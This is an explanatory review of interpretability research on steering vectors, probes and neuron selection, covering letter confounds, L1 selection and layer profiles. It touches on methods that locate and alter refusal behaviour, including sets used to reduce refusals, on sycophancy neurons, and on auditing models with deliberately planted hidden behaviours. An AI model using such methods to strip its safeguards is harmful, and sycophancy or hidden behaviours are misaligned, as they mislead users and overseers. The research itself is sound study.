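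Sorting examples by whether the model answered correctly is least reliable when its errors all fall on one kind of answer. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, gave Llama-3.2-1B pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied or contradicted the second. The model answered "entailment" almost regardless of the sentences, so it got nearly all the valid inferences right and all the contradictions wrong. Sorting these pairs by outcome was therefore nearly the same as sorting them by label.

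Yuan and Vlachos built a vector from the difference between a model's successes and failures, but it pushed the model towards a label instead of repairing its logic. Applying the vector only to the contradictions raised accuracy on them from zero to 100 per cent. Applying it to inferences that the model already handled lowered accuracy from 99.6 to 40.4 per cent, because the model now called many of them contradictions. Extracting the direction by principal component analysis, which looks for the main axis of variation instead of subtracting averages, caused a similar drop, to 44.2 per cent. Changing the formula could not fix the problem because it lay in the examples.

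### Reassigning the answer letters

Multiple-choice questions make it easy to label a behaviour, but they tie each answer to a letter. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, tested how much of a steering vector's effect comes from the letter. Their main dataset, NormBank, contains questions about whether an action is taboo, normal or expected in a given context. Its pairs are well matched. For example, cooking on a boat is taboo for an engineer but expected of a chef.

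The researchers built vectors from activations recorded just before the model gave its answer, with A standing for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. They then kept the vectors fixed and changed what the letters stood for. For example, a vector meant to move the model from "taboo" to "expected" was built when that meant moving from A to C. If A now stands for "expected", the vector should push the model toward A if it encodes the judgment, but still toward C if it encodes the letter.

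The table gives average results for four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each number is the change in the log-probability of the target answer relative to the answer the vector is meant to steer the model away from, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length.

| Meaning of A, B, C | Effect on the original letters | Effect on the intended meanings |
|---|---|---|
| taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
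| expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

With the original letters, the two explanations predict the same result, so a test in that format can't distinguish them. Under every other assignment, the vectors moved the old letters more than the meanings, and in the two where all three letters changed meaning, they moved the model slightly away from the intended answer. The pattern also held for the 309 pairs that models answered correctly under all six assignments before any steering, so confusion over the new letters doesn't fully explain it.

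Gao, Peng and colleagues also shuffled the order of the options and replaced the letters with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3. In all four models, the effect depended more on an option's label than on its position in the list. It also carried over to the new labels, but much more weakly. For example, a vector towards C also raised Z and 3.

The researchers separated out the part of each vector that lay in the directions to which the letter scores were most sensitive. This part made up 15.4 per cent of the vector's squared length but produced 96.3 per cent of the effect on the letters. The other 84.6 per cent had almost no effect on the letters and little on the meanings. Methods that select units by the size of their difference may therefore pick units whose differences hardly affect the answer.

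The letter problem is common but not universal. One of the four models, Qwen2.5-7B, followed the meaning more than the letter in the full test with shuffled rows and new labels. The four models also did so on average in Social Chemistry 101, a dataset that asks whether actions are bad, ok or good, although that test used a different steering strength and, in most of the models, earlier layers. A researcher can't know in advance whether the problem will occur.

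Multiple-choice results also don't reliably predict what a model will write. Gao, Peng and colleagues rebuilt the published refusal vectors of Panickssery and colleagues for two Llama-2 models. The vectors strongly shifted the choice between A and B towards refusal, but did not increase refusals in open-ended answers. Sycophancy vectors did not increase sycophancy on the multiple-choice questions, but clearly increased it in free text.

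### When a probe does worse than guessing

Even a carefully balanced set can produce a misleading score. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) looked for activations that encode who did what to whom. It used sentences in groups of four, such as "The doctor treated the lawyer", "The lawyer was treated by the doctor" and the same two with the roles reversed. Each person acts in half of the sentences and comes first in half, so averaging over a group removes the effect of word order. The main set contains 2,400 sentences built from three pairs of people: doctor and nurse, teacher and student, driver and passenger.

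A linear probe on the residual stream of Qwen3.6-27B at the last token of the sentence decoded a person's role with an accuracy of 0.989 when the same pairs appeared in training and testing. Probes trained on two pairs and tested on the third had an accuracy of only 0.28 to 0.32, depending on which part of the stream they read, while guessing would give 0.50.

A probe that has learned nothing useful scores about 0.50. So does one whose threshold is so far off for the new pair that it gives every sentence the same label, because half the sentences have that label. A probe that scores 0.28 is systematically wrong. Reversing its labels would give 0.72, so the activations contain information about role, but its sign is flipped relative to the training pairs.

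This can happen on every held-out pair at once. Suppose an activation is higher by 1 for the person acting in the first pair, higher by 1 in the second and lower by 2 in the third. A probe fitted to any one pair can decode role perfectly. A probe trained on the first two learns that a high value means "acting" and gets the third pair entirely wrong. A probe trained on the second and third learns that a high value means "acted upon", because the third pair's effect is larger, and gets the first pair wrong. The same happens when the second pair is held out. Whenever the effects cancel across all the pairs, the net effect in the training pairs is the opposite of the effect in the held-out pair.

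Dawlah and colleagues attribute the inversion to "the probing setup" and give no more specific cause, so it is unknown whether this happened in the role experiment. Three pairs also allow only three held-out tests, however many sentences each contains.

Yuan and Vlachos found a similar reversal between layers. Probes trained to tell right from wrong answers in the early layers of two models were wrong about 86 per cent of the time in the late layers. They attribute this to the failed contradictions having moved close to the entailments by then, but say a general shift in the activations could also have contributed.

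Dawlah and colleagues got better results at the token that names the person in question, where probes trained on two pairs scored 0.594 to 0.644 on the third, depending on the model. That is above chance but far below 0.989, so most of what the probe had used at the end of the sentence was apparently specific to the people in it. In Qwen3.6-27B, a random 16-dimensional slice of the stream transferred better than the whole stream, at 0.713 against 0.594. A probe with fewer dimensions is less able to fit the peculiarities of its training pairs.

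### Do the pairs agree with each other?

Each matched pair gives its own difference vector, and researchers can check whether these vectors point the same way before they use the average. The usual measure is

agreement = (1/N) × Σᵢ cos(v, dᵢ)

where dᵢ is the difference within pair i, v is the average of all N differences, and cos is their cosine similarity.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, calculated this for 36 multiple-choice datasets about the personality and conduct of AI assistants, using Llama-2-7B-chat. Steering made the intended answer less likely on about a third of the test questions, ranging from 3 to 50 per cent between datasets. In datasets with higher agreement, steering had a larger average effect and made the intended answer less likely on fewer questions.

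The result holds in newer models. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested six models on 38 datasets and found correlations of 0.63 to 0.82 between agreement and the strength of steering, so agreement accounts for roughly 40 to 67 per cent of the variation in strength. A signal-to-noise ratio, which divides the squared length of the average difference by the variation within the two classes, was a slightly better predictor in five of the six models. All the datasets were multiple-choice, and 26 came from the collection that Braun and colleagues used, so the replication is weaker evidence that the result extends to new behaviours than that it extends to new models.

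High agreement between the difference vectors shows that the pairs have something in common, but it may not be the behaviour. For example, if the positive answer were always labelled A and the negative answer B, every difference vector would include the same change from B to A, which would raise the agreement.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a longer version of the 36-dataset study, compares seven ways of writing the examples. In the standard format, most datasets needed about 150 pairs before the vector settled, meaning that its cosine similarity with a vector from 500 pairs exceeded 0.95. Some other formats put an instruction encouraging the behaviour before every positive example and one discouraging it before every negative example, and recorded activations before any answer. With these formats, ten pairs were usually enough, because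 the differences in activations agreed much more closely across pairs. But the resulting vectors steered no better overall, probably because the instructions are themselves a difference that all the pairs share.

Agreement therefore helps predict which datasets will work in a given format, but is a poor guide to which format to use. Vectors for the same behaviour from different formats had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, so some were almost perpendicular. The choice of questions can also affect a vector's direction. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) built two vectors from 80 question pairs each, both times subtracting wrong answers from correct ones, and the two pointed in different directions. It also notes that a plain average gives more weight to pairs with longer difference vectors.

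Bhattarai and Alhanai ran a simulation in which they knew the true direction of the behaviour. Agreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with how closely the average difference matched that direction. All other features varied at random in both classes, so the simulation included noise but no confounds. The result therefore supports using agreement to check whether the sample is clean enough, but not whether the contrast is the right one.

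### Checks to run before selecting any units

Testing on held-out pairs is only informative if related examples stay in the same split. If one sentence about a doctor and a nurse is in the training set and another is in the test set, the probe can score well by using features of doctors and nurses. Gao, Peng and colleagues assigned each combination of setting and behaviour in NormBank entirely to training, validation or testing. Researchers can do the same with topics, sentence templates and answer words, but they need enough separate groups of each kind for the average score to be meaningful.

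Shuffling the labels shows how large the differences would be by chance. The researcher randomly reassigns the examples to the two sides, recalculates every contrast score and repeats this many times. Eight positive and eight negative prompts can be divided in 12,870 ways, or in 256 ways if they are matched pairs and labels can only switch within a pair. This check is especially useful for methods that always keep a fixed share of units.

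However, shuffling all the labels can't detect a confound, because it breaks the link between label and topic as well as the link between label and behaviour. Shuffling labels only among examples on the same topic preserves any imbalance between topics, so a neuron that responds to topic alone will score about as high on the shuffled sets as on the real one. The eight harmful and eight harmless prompts are almost unusable for this test, because hardly any topic appears in both groups.

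For multiple-choice sets, researchers can compute the difference separately for each assignment of letters to meanings and compare the results. Averaging the results also partly reduces the influence of the letters. When Gao, Peng and colleagues averaged the vectors from all six assignments, the advantage of letter over meaning shrank in every model. Meaning now had the larger effect in Llama and Gemma, and the letter had only a slight advantage in Mistral. With the original letters, the averaged vector had an effect of 1.26, down from 4.62, which suggests that much of the original effect came from the letters. The test reused the six assignments that went into the average, so it doesn't show how well the vector would work in an entirely new format.

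Recording activations at a second token position helps show whether a difference comes from the answer format. Gao, Peng and colleagues also recorded them at the end of the scenario, before the model had seen the question or the options. The resulting vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.03 to 0.18 with the originals, and their effect on the letters was 98.3 per cent smaller. Their effect on the meanings, already small, also fell by more than half. Using the earlier token removed the influence of the letters but didn't produce a vector that could change the judgment, perhaps because the model hadn't yet judged the scenario, or because it had done so in a form that adding this vector doesn't affect.

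## How few activations are enough, and are they the only ones?

Published selections range from two neurons to 20,000. These sizes can't be compared directly as measures of how compact each behaviour is, because the studies count different units and use different tests of whether a selection is enough. Some require only that the selection predict a behaviour, while others require that it change the behaviour, or produce it while all the other neurons stay at their average values.

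### What the reported sizes count

Gao and colleagues report some of the smallest sets. In the six models they tested, H-Neurons made up 0.01 to 0.35 of every thousand neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share was 0.02 per thousand, or about nine neurons. They then tested whether a probe on these neurons could tell right from wrong answers to questions from TriviaQA, the trivia dataset they also used for training. They gave the probe one answer per question, and half the answers were wrong. Its accuracy was 70 to 84 per cent, depending on the model, while a probe on the same number of random neurons reached 56 to 68 per cent.

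The random neurons did better than guessing, which would give 50 per cent. In Llama-3.3-70B, roughly two dozen of them reached 68.4 per cent, so much of the network must contain information about wrong answers. The H-Neurons scored 14 to 20 percentage points higher than the random neurons, so they carry more of this information than an average handful, but they aren't necessarily the best handful or the only good one.

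Arora and colleagues used a stricter test, the two-part one described earlier, to study how Llama-3.1-8B chooses between singular and plural verbs. They selected neurons using 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence types and tested them on 40 other pairs. About 100 MLP neurons were enough to control the choice, and about 200 passed both parts of the test almost perfectly. The model kept nearly all of its preference for the right verb when all the other MLP neurons were fixed at their averages, and lost nearly all of it when only the selected neurons were fixed at theirs.

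This count treats one neuron at two token positions as two units, so the number of distinct neurons can be lower. It also leaves out the attention heads, which work normally throughout the test, so the 200 neurons are not the whole mechanism that connects a subject to its verb.

Other technical choices also greatly change how many units are needed for the same behaviour. When Arora and colleagues selected entries of the MLP's output instead of neuron activations, they needed about a hundred times as many units. They also needed more neurons when their attribution method was integrated gradients rather than RelP, which replaces the network's nonlinear steps with linear approximations before tracing the output back.

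Chen, Wang and colleagues made a much larger selection in an older paper, *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (2024). They compared a model before and after safety training and ranked its neurons by how much their activations differed on the same text. While the earlier version wrote its answers, they replaced the activations of its top-ranked neurons with those from the safety-trained version, increasing the number of neurons step by step. Replacing the activations of 20,000 neurons recovered what they describe as over 90 per cent of the safety performance, while doing the same with random neurons in the same layers had no effect. The 20,000 neurons were 5.7 per cent of the total in Llama-2-7B, 4.4 per cent in Mistral-7B and 2.9 per cent in Gemma-7B.

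The 90 per cent is a ratio of scores from an automatic rater, on which lower numbers mean safer answers. On the main test set, Gemma-7B scored −8.2 before the replacement and −12.6 after it, while the safety-trained version scored −13.6. The replacement reached 93 per cent of the safety-trained score but closed only 81 per cent of the gap between the original and safety-trained scores. Chen and colleagues also used a form of safety training that could only rescale MLP activations, so their selection was unlikely to miss an important change elsewhere in the model.

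In *A Few Bad Neurons*, O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to recognise sycophantic answers from sparse autoencoder features at several layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They then converted the probe's weights into weights on the model's own units and selected units, from the largest weight down, until these made up 20 per cent of the total weight. This took 3.2 per cent of the units in the smaller model and 2.8 per cent in the larger one.

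The paper calls these units MLP neurons, but it describes them as entries of the vector that the MLP reads from the residual stream, and the architecture gives individual entries no meaning. O'Brien and colleagues then trained only the weights attached to the selected entries. Every neuron in a layer has a weight for every entry, so this training changes all the neurons in that layer slightly rather than a few of them a lot.

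In both models, the share of sycophantic choices fell on questions about language research and philosophy but rose on politics. In Gemma-2-2B, it fell from 91 to 50 per cent on language research and from 90 to 50 per cent on philosophy, and rose from 50 to 80 per cent on politics. In Gemma-2-9B, it fell from 99 to 83 per cent on language research and from 99 to 61 per cent on philosophy, and rose from 74 to 86 per cent on politics. Picking between the two answers at random would also give 50 per cent, so the smaller model may have stopped telling the options apart instead of becoming less influenced by the user's opinion.

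| Work | Behaviour | Unit counted | Size | What determines the size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | False answers | MLP neuron | 0.01 to 0.35 per thousand | An L1 penalty, whose strength the researchers choose by search |
| Arora and colleagues | Verb agreement | MLP neuron at one token position | About 100 to 200 | How many it takes to pass the two-part test |
| Contrastive neuron attribution | Refusal | MLP neuron | 1 per thousand | A fixed share |
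| O'Brien and colleagues | Sycophancy | Entry of the residual stream | 28 to 32 per thousand | A fixed share of the probe's total weight |
| Chen and colleagues | Safe answers | MLP neuron | 29 to 57 per thousand | A cutoff of 20,000, enough to restore most of the safety score |

When researchers select a fixed share of neurons, that share isn't evidence of how many neurons a behaviour involves. When they use a penalty to select neurons instead, they don't choose the number directly, but it still depends on how strong the penalty is. Gao and colleagues report about 160 H-Neurons in Mistral-7B and about nine in Llama-3.1-8B, although the two models have the same number of neurons.

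Two teams can also find sets of different sizes in the same model. In Gemma 3 4B, Gao and colleagues found 0.10 H-Neurons per thousand neurons, or about 35. Cavus and colleagues, also using TriviaQA, found nine in that model and as few as two in a medical version of the model. Their sets are smaller even though they kept neurons with both positive and negative weights. They labelled whole responses instead of answer tokens and fixed the penalty in advance. The number of training examples also affects the size of the set, because the prediction error is summed over all the examples while the penalty is not. With more data, a fixed penalty has less effect and excludes fewer neurons.

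### Why a penalty can leave out equally good neurons

Suppose that neuron B's value is always 1.05 times neuron A's, so each predicts the behaviour equally well. Suppose also that the best prediction needs a score of twice A's value. A probe can reach that score by putting all its weight on A, all of it on B, or some on each.

An L1 penalty adds up the sizes of the weights, while an L2 penalty, the other common choice, adds up their squares. Under L2, one large weight therefore adds more to the penalty than two weights half its size.

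| Weights on A and B | L1 penalty | L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 0 and 1.905 | **1.90** | 3.63 |
| 1 and 0.952 | 1.95 | **1.91** |

All three rows give the same predictions, so only the penalty determines which one a probe learns. The L1 probe puts all the weight on B, because B reaches the required score with a slightly smaller weight. The L2 probe divides the weight almost equally.

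In real data, noise can determine which member of a correlated group looks slightly more predictive, and a new sample can reverse the order. Cavus and colleagues cite a 2005 paper by Zou and Hastie showing that selection with an L1 penalty is arbitrary within groups of correlated variables. Zou and Hastie proposed the elastic net, which combines L1 and L2 penalties and tends to keep or drop correlated variables together.

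### Would other neurons do as well?

Cavus and colleagues looked for signs of this problem in Gemma 3 4B. They selected neurons separately on three collections of questions and ran three checks each time. They searched for unselected neurons that correlated with each selected one. They repeated the selection five times on resampled training data, which repeats some examples and leaves out others. They also trained an L2 probe to see whether its highest-weighted neurons matched the L1 selection.

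| Questions | Neurons selected | Correlated above 0.7 with an unselected neuron | Average overlap (Jaccard) between resamples | Also at the top of the L2 ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 1 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 2 |
| NQ-Open (web searches) | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0 |

Nineteen of the 22 selected neurons had a close partner outside the set. Cavus and colleagues conclude that the selected neurons predict hallucination but are not its only location. The conclusion is probably right, though the three checks don't support it equally well.

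At a correlation of 0.7, one neuron accounts for about half of the variation in the other, so it is only a partial substitute. The highest correlation was 0.973, which makes those two neurons nearly interchangeable. Each selected neuron had almost 350,000 possible partners, and the paper doesn't report how often a randomly chosen neuron has a partner correlated above 0.7. Some of the correlation may also come from the CETT measure, since a fall in a layer's total output raises the values of all its neurons together.

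The overlap between resamples is far above chance. A Jaccard overlap of 0.47 means that two sets of ten neurons share six or seven, while two random sets of ten from this model would almost never share any. But a stable selection isn't necessarily the only one that would work. On the biomedical questions, the resamples agreed most often even though all eight neurons had close partners. The invented example shows how this can happen. If B is reliably a little stronger than A, the L1 probe will pick B every time, even though A would do as well.

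Agreement with the L2 probe was between 0 and 25 per cent. This is a clear sign of correlated neurons, but it doesn't show that the L1 probe chose badly. If an L2 probe divides a weight of 2 among fifty similar neurons, each gets 0.04, and an unrelated neuron with a weight of 0.1 ranks above all of them. The most informative group in the model could then be missing from the top of the L2 ranking.

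Cavus and colleagues treat a selection as doubtful if more than about 30 per cent of its neurons have a correlation above 0.7 with a partner neuron, if resamples overlap by less than 0.7, or if fewer than half of its neurons appear at the top of the L2 ranking. They describe these thresholds as guidelines with no theoretical basis. A more direct test would be to retrain the probe without the selected neurons and measure how much accuracy it loses. Cavus and colleagues propose a related test, intervening on the correlated partners, but leave it for later work.

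Detection held up in the replication but was somewhat weaker than in the original study. On the closest like-for-like measure, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on right and on wrong answers), the replication scored 71.2 per cent and the original 76.9 per cent. Cavus and colleagues state that detection was stronger, but for TriviaQA they compare two different measures. Their 0.311 is how far their AUROC of 0.811 lies above 0.5, while the original's 0.149 is the difference in accuracy between H-Neurons and random neurons. The original figures also match those that Gao and colleagues report for Gemma 3 4B, although Cavus and colleagues say they come from a different model family.

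### Different selections that produce the same effect

Different attribution methods identify different units as important. Eswar and colleagues selected rows of weight matrices with layer-wise relevance propagation and with integrated gradients. In all four models and for every category of harm, the top 1 per cent of rows from the two methods had a Jaccard overlap of 3 to 6 per cent, compared with about 0.5 per cent expected by chance. Each list therefore shared about 6 to 11 per cent of its rows with the other. Zeroing either method's rows nonetheless made the models refuse more often. In Llama-3.1-8B, it raised refusals of hateful and criminal requests to between 82 and 95 per cent.

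Eswar and colleagues describe refusal as redundant, meaning that many different sets of rows are each enough to install it. This doesn't mean that one set takes over when another is removed. They removed rows that push the model towards complying, which would have changed little if other rows could have taken over that job.

A balance of many small influences explains the result better. If 100 rows each add one point towards complying, and the rest of the model adds 90 points towards refusing, the model complies by a margin of ten. Removing any 11 of the 100 rows makes it refuse, so two methods can each find a set of 11 that works, even if the sets share no rows. Neither set is the location of refusal. The size of the sets depends on how close the decision was, so it doesn't show how many rows took part.

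This may also help explain why estimates of how much of a model is involved in refusal differ so much. Eswar and colleagues note that earlier work attributed refusal variously to a single direction, several independent directions, and one MLP neuron that is enough by itself. These findings are compatible if each describes one way to change whether the model refuses.

The sycophancy study offers weaker evidence of the same kind. O'Brien and colleagues repeated their training with entries chosen by a probe on the plain residual stream. This probe's largest weights were very different from the first probe's, but the results had the same pattern. Gemma-2-2B made the sycophantic choice 50 per cent of the time on language research, 54 per cent on philosophy and 86 per cent on politics. They didn't train a randomly chosen set of entries for comparison, so the choice of entries may have contributed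 little to either result.

Repeating a selection on new data can't show which method is right, because a method can make the same mistake every time. Eswar and colleagues compared the rankings that several methods produced from eight texts and from 128. They then zeroed the 30 per cent of rows that each method ranked as least important and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Ranking rows by average activation gave nearly the same result at both sample sizes, with an overlap of 0.93, but zeroing the lowest-ranked rows raised perplexity to about 140,000. Layer-wise relevance propagation had a lower overlap, 0.64, but zeroing its lowest-ranked rows raised perplexity only to about 830. For integrated gradients, the overlap was 0.76 and the perplexity was 98.

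The verb agreement result comes closest to showing that the neurons found are the only ones behind a behaviour. When Arora and colleagues held about 200 neurons at their average values, the model lost almost all of its preference for the right verb, so no other neurons made up for their loss. But holding fewer of these neurons might have been enough to remove the preference. Verb agreement is also a narrow behaviour, with two possible answers and four sentence types, whereas refusal and hallucination can arise in many more ways.

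### Are neurons the right units to count?

Counting neurons is informative only if a neuron is a meaningful unit, which is doubtful because some neurons respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neuron for several unrelated concepts. A list of selected neurons would then be hard to interpret even if it were complete.

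In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, proposed as a working hypothesis that researchers had misread this evidence. Cammarata attributes much of the confusion in an early image model to its architecture and to weak tools for studying it. Later improvements to the architecture, with no change in the model's size or training data, made 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret.

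Tigges and colleagues, also at Goodfire, tested the idea on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts language model that divides its MLP neurons into groups called experts and runs only some experts on each token. Zeroing the weakest 92.2 per cent of the active experts' neurons raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9 per cent. Most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the others.

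Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Given only a description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, but the descriptions also did fairly well in a harder test, where the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values estimated from the description. This undid 73 per cent of the damage that replacing those activations could undo. The researchers concede that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

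Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellows programme, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what activates them. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at the same time. This means that a neuron's contribution to any one text usually has a single meaning, though the neuron can still do unrelated jobs in different texts.

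A selection of readable neurons isn't necessarily unique, though. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the many neurons involved in recalling a fact represent concepts related to it. If ten readable neurons all contribute information about the same city, a method that reports only one of them has found a real part of the mechanism but missed the other nine.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, disputes how sparse the networks are. The post applies the same limit, a 2.9 per cent rise in loss, to 23 open models and asks how many neurons each needs per token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. It also rises with size in the three other families of ordinary, non-expert models. For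 the model that Goodfire tested, the required share was 12 per cent once the post included an expert that runs on every token and ranked all the active neurons together.

These numbers are consistent with the 200 neurons for verb agreement. Preserving a model's predictions on ordinary text requires whatever it uses for grammar, facts, style and topic, whereas choosing between "is" and "are" requires only one distinction. The verb agreement test also kept the other neurons at their average values instead of setting them to zero. A small selected set is therefore only a small part of what the model is doing at that moment, and the test used to select it doesn't measure the rest.

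testingthewaters (2026) raises a different objection in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, about the purpose of readable neurons. The post recalls that interpretability researchers set out to explain unexpected and harmful behaviour and, if possible, to predict it in models that don't exist yet. It praises the Goodfire work but notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether that work applies to those companies' unpublished architectures.

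The results so far are modest by that standard. Arora and colleagues traced how Llama-3.1-8B answers when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found 257 neurons that contributed strongly, then hand-picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which formed groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". The connections are harder to reduce than the neurons. For verb agreement, they started from the top 1,000 neurons and needed about 100,000 connections between them to preserve over 80 per cent of the behaviour. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Both tasks are also far simpler than deciding whether to deceive a user.

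Neurons have been of some use for more complex behaviour. In the second part of their work, Shone and Dunlap report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had deliberately added to models through extra training. Comparing each neuron before and after the extra training narrows the search to whatever that training changed. This comparison usually isn't possible for behaviour that a model acquired in its original training.

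## In which layers do the selected activations lie?

Contrastive neuron attribution selects refusal neurons mostly from the last few layers of a model, but it selects neurons for unrelated tasks there too. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* reports neuron counts by layer for three tasks: refusing harmful requests, naming capital cities and matching verbs to their subjects. The counts are for the assistant versions of two small models, Llama-3.2-1B with 16 layers and Qwen2.5-3B with 36, and include the 200 neurons with the largest contrast scores for each task. The bottom row shows the shares that an even spread across the layers would produce.

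| Task | Llama, last 3 of 16 layers | Llama, last 4 of 16 | Qwen, last 3 of 36 layers | Qwen, last 9 of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 87% | 90% | 58% | 95% |
| Capital cities | 86.5% | 92% | 68.5% | 100% |
| Verb agreement | 82.5% | 87.5% | 57.5% | 97% |
| Even spread | 18.75% | 25% | 8.3% | 25% |

In Llama, the last three layers hold more than four times the share of selected neurons that they would if the neurons were spread evenly across layers, and in Qwen about seven or eight times. This concentration is not specific to refusal. The profiles can't be matched to their tasks without labels, and in Qwen the neurons for capital cities are even more concentrated at the end than those for refusal. If only the refusal neurons were this late, their depth might suggest, for example, that the model decides whether to refuse after it has worked out what the request means.

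The paper says the pattern holds across all the architectures it tested, but it profiled only these two models and leaves the larger ones to later work. It also places the neurons in roughly the final 10 per cent of layers. This fits Qwen better than Llama, because the last three layers make up 8 per cent of Qwen's layers and 19 per cent of Llama's. Even in Qwen, 42 per cent of the refusal neurons lie before the last three layers. The profiled sets also differ in size from the sets used to reduce refusals, which contain 0.1 per cent of a model's neurons, or about 131 in Llama-3.2-1B and 396 in Qwen2.5-3B.

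At least some refusal neurons lie much earlier in a larger model, the assistant version of Llama-3.1-8B. *Model Neuroscience*, an article from Nous Research, whose researchers developed the method, plots 200 of this model's high-scoring refusal neurons. They occupy 15 of the layers from 11 to 31, the last layer (numbering starts at 0). According to the article, these figures describe only the plotted sample. The range also doesn't show how many neurons each layer contains, so most could still be near the end, but the earliest are only about a third of the way through the model.

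### Could the score itself favour late layers?

Contrastive neuron attribution compares raw differences across all layers, so it will favour late layers if activations are larger there. Because the method keeps only the most extreme scores, a small difference in scale can greatly affect the ranking.

As a rough calculation for Llama-3.2-1B, which has 131,072 MLP neurons, suppose that every contrast score is normally distributed noise and that the scores in the last three layers have a spread 35 per cent larger than those in the other 13. To keep 200 neurons, the cutoff must be about 3.6 standard deviations from zero for a neuron in the first 13 layers. The same cutoff is only about 2.7 standard deviations from zero for a neuron in the last three, so that neuron is more likely to be selected.

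| | Neurons | Chance of passing the cutoff | Neurons selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 13 layers | 106,496 | 0.027% | about 28 |
| Last 3 layers | 24,576 | 0.69% | about 170 |

The last three layers would supply about 86 per cent of the selection, even though no neuron in this example is related to any task. The average across the paper's three tasks is 85 per cent. Real activations tend to have more extreme values than a normal distribution, so a larger difference in scale would probably be needed to produce the same profile. The calculation shows that a profile like this one is weak evidence about where a model handles a task, but not that the selected neurons are noise.

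The paper doesn't report how the size of activations changes with depth, so it is unclear whether late activations are larger in these two models. The scale explanation is therefore still a hypothesis. It would fit Pandey's result for Gemma-3-27B, although scale shifted that selection towards the start of the model rather than the end.

The selected activations could also concentrate in late layers because those layers are close to the output. The method records activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model chooses the first word of its reply. The two sets of prompts will often lead to different first words, such as "is" and "are", or the first word of an apology and that of an explanation. A contrast between them would then select neurons that promote particular words, whatever behaviour the researcher meant to study. This could happen in base models too, since they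 continue different prompts with different words.

Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model. A neuron in a middle layer can therefore promote a word much as one near the end can. If the neurons that promote the next word do cluster in late layers, a more likely reason than their closeness to the output is that the model hasn't determined the word any earlier.

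Researchers could easily test both explanations. To test the effect of activation size, they could shuffle the prompt labels and repeat the selection many times. If the shuffled selections fell in layers as late as the real one did, the profile would reflect activation size rather than the task. To test the effect of closeness to the output, they could record activations at an earlier token, where the next word doesn't depend on the behaviour, and see whether the selected neurons move to earlier layers.

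### Other scores point to other layers

Eswar and colleagues provide indirect evidence for the scale explanation in their audit of methods for ranking rows of weight matrices. One of the simplest scores, called magnitude, is the average size of the weights in a row. It uses no text at all. Another, called Wanda, also takes account of the row's inputs:

score of row i = Σⱼ |Wᵢⱼ| × typical size of input j

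In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, both scores increase towards the late layers, while the attribution methods' scores are concentrated in the early and middle layers. All of these scores were measured on ordinary text, so they show which layers matter for predicting words in general, not for any one behaviour.

The Wanda score is related to activation size because a row multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results to get its output. If all these products had the same sign, the output would be about as large as the score. Rows in late layers can therefore produce larger outputs, although products with opposite signs may cancel and keep the output small. A Llama neuron multiplies two such sums to get its activation, so if both sums grew, their growth would compound. However, the audit covers every linear step in the model, not just the rows that feed into neurons.

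The effect of removing a row can depend heavily on its layer. Eswar and colleagues zeroed 30 per cent of Llama-3.1-8B's rows. Perplexity rose to about 762,000 when the rows were drawn at random from the whole model, to about 830 when layer-wise relevance propagation chose them, and to 459 for a control set matched by layer to the chosen rows. Nearly all of the method's advantage over random selection therefore came from choosing the right layers.

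The layers selected for refusal depend on both the attribution method and the model, so a claim about where refusal lies is incomplete unless it names both. In Llama-3.1-8B, layer-wise relevance propagation gives more weight to late layers and integrated gradients to early ones, yet zeroing the rows that either method selects makes the model refuse more often. In Qwen3-8B, both methods give more weight to early layers.

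Eswar and colleagues suggest that changes to early rows have more layers in which to grow. In Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing the rows from integrated gradients produced more refusals for the same number of rows, but the model also refused more harmless requests. For requests about adult content, they found no setting that kept refusals of the harmless versions at or below 10 per cent without making the model's text much worse. They conclude that the better method for a model is the one that favours the layers where that model computes refusal. This is hard to test without a way to find those layers that doesn't rely on attribution.

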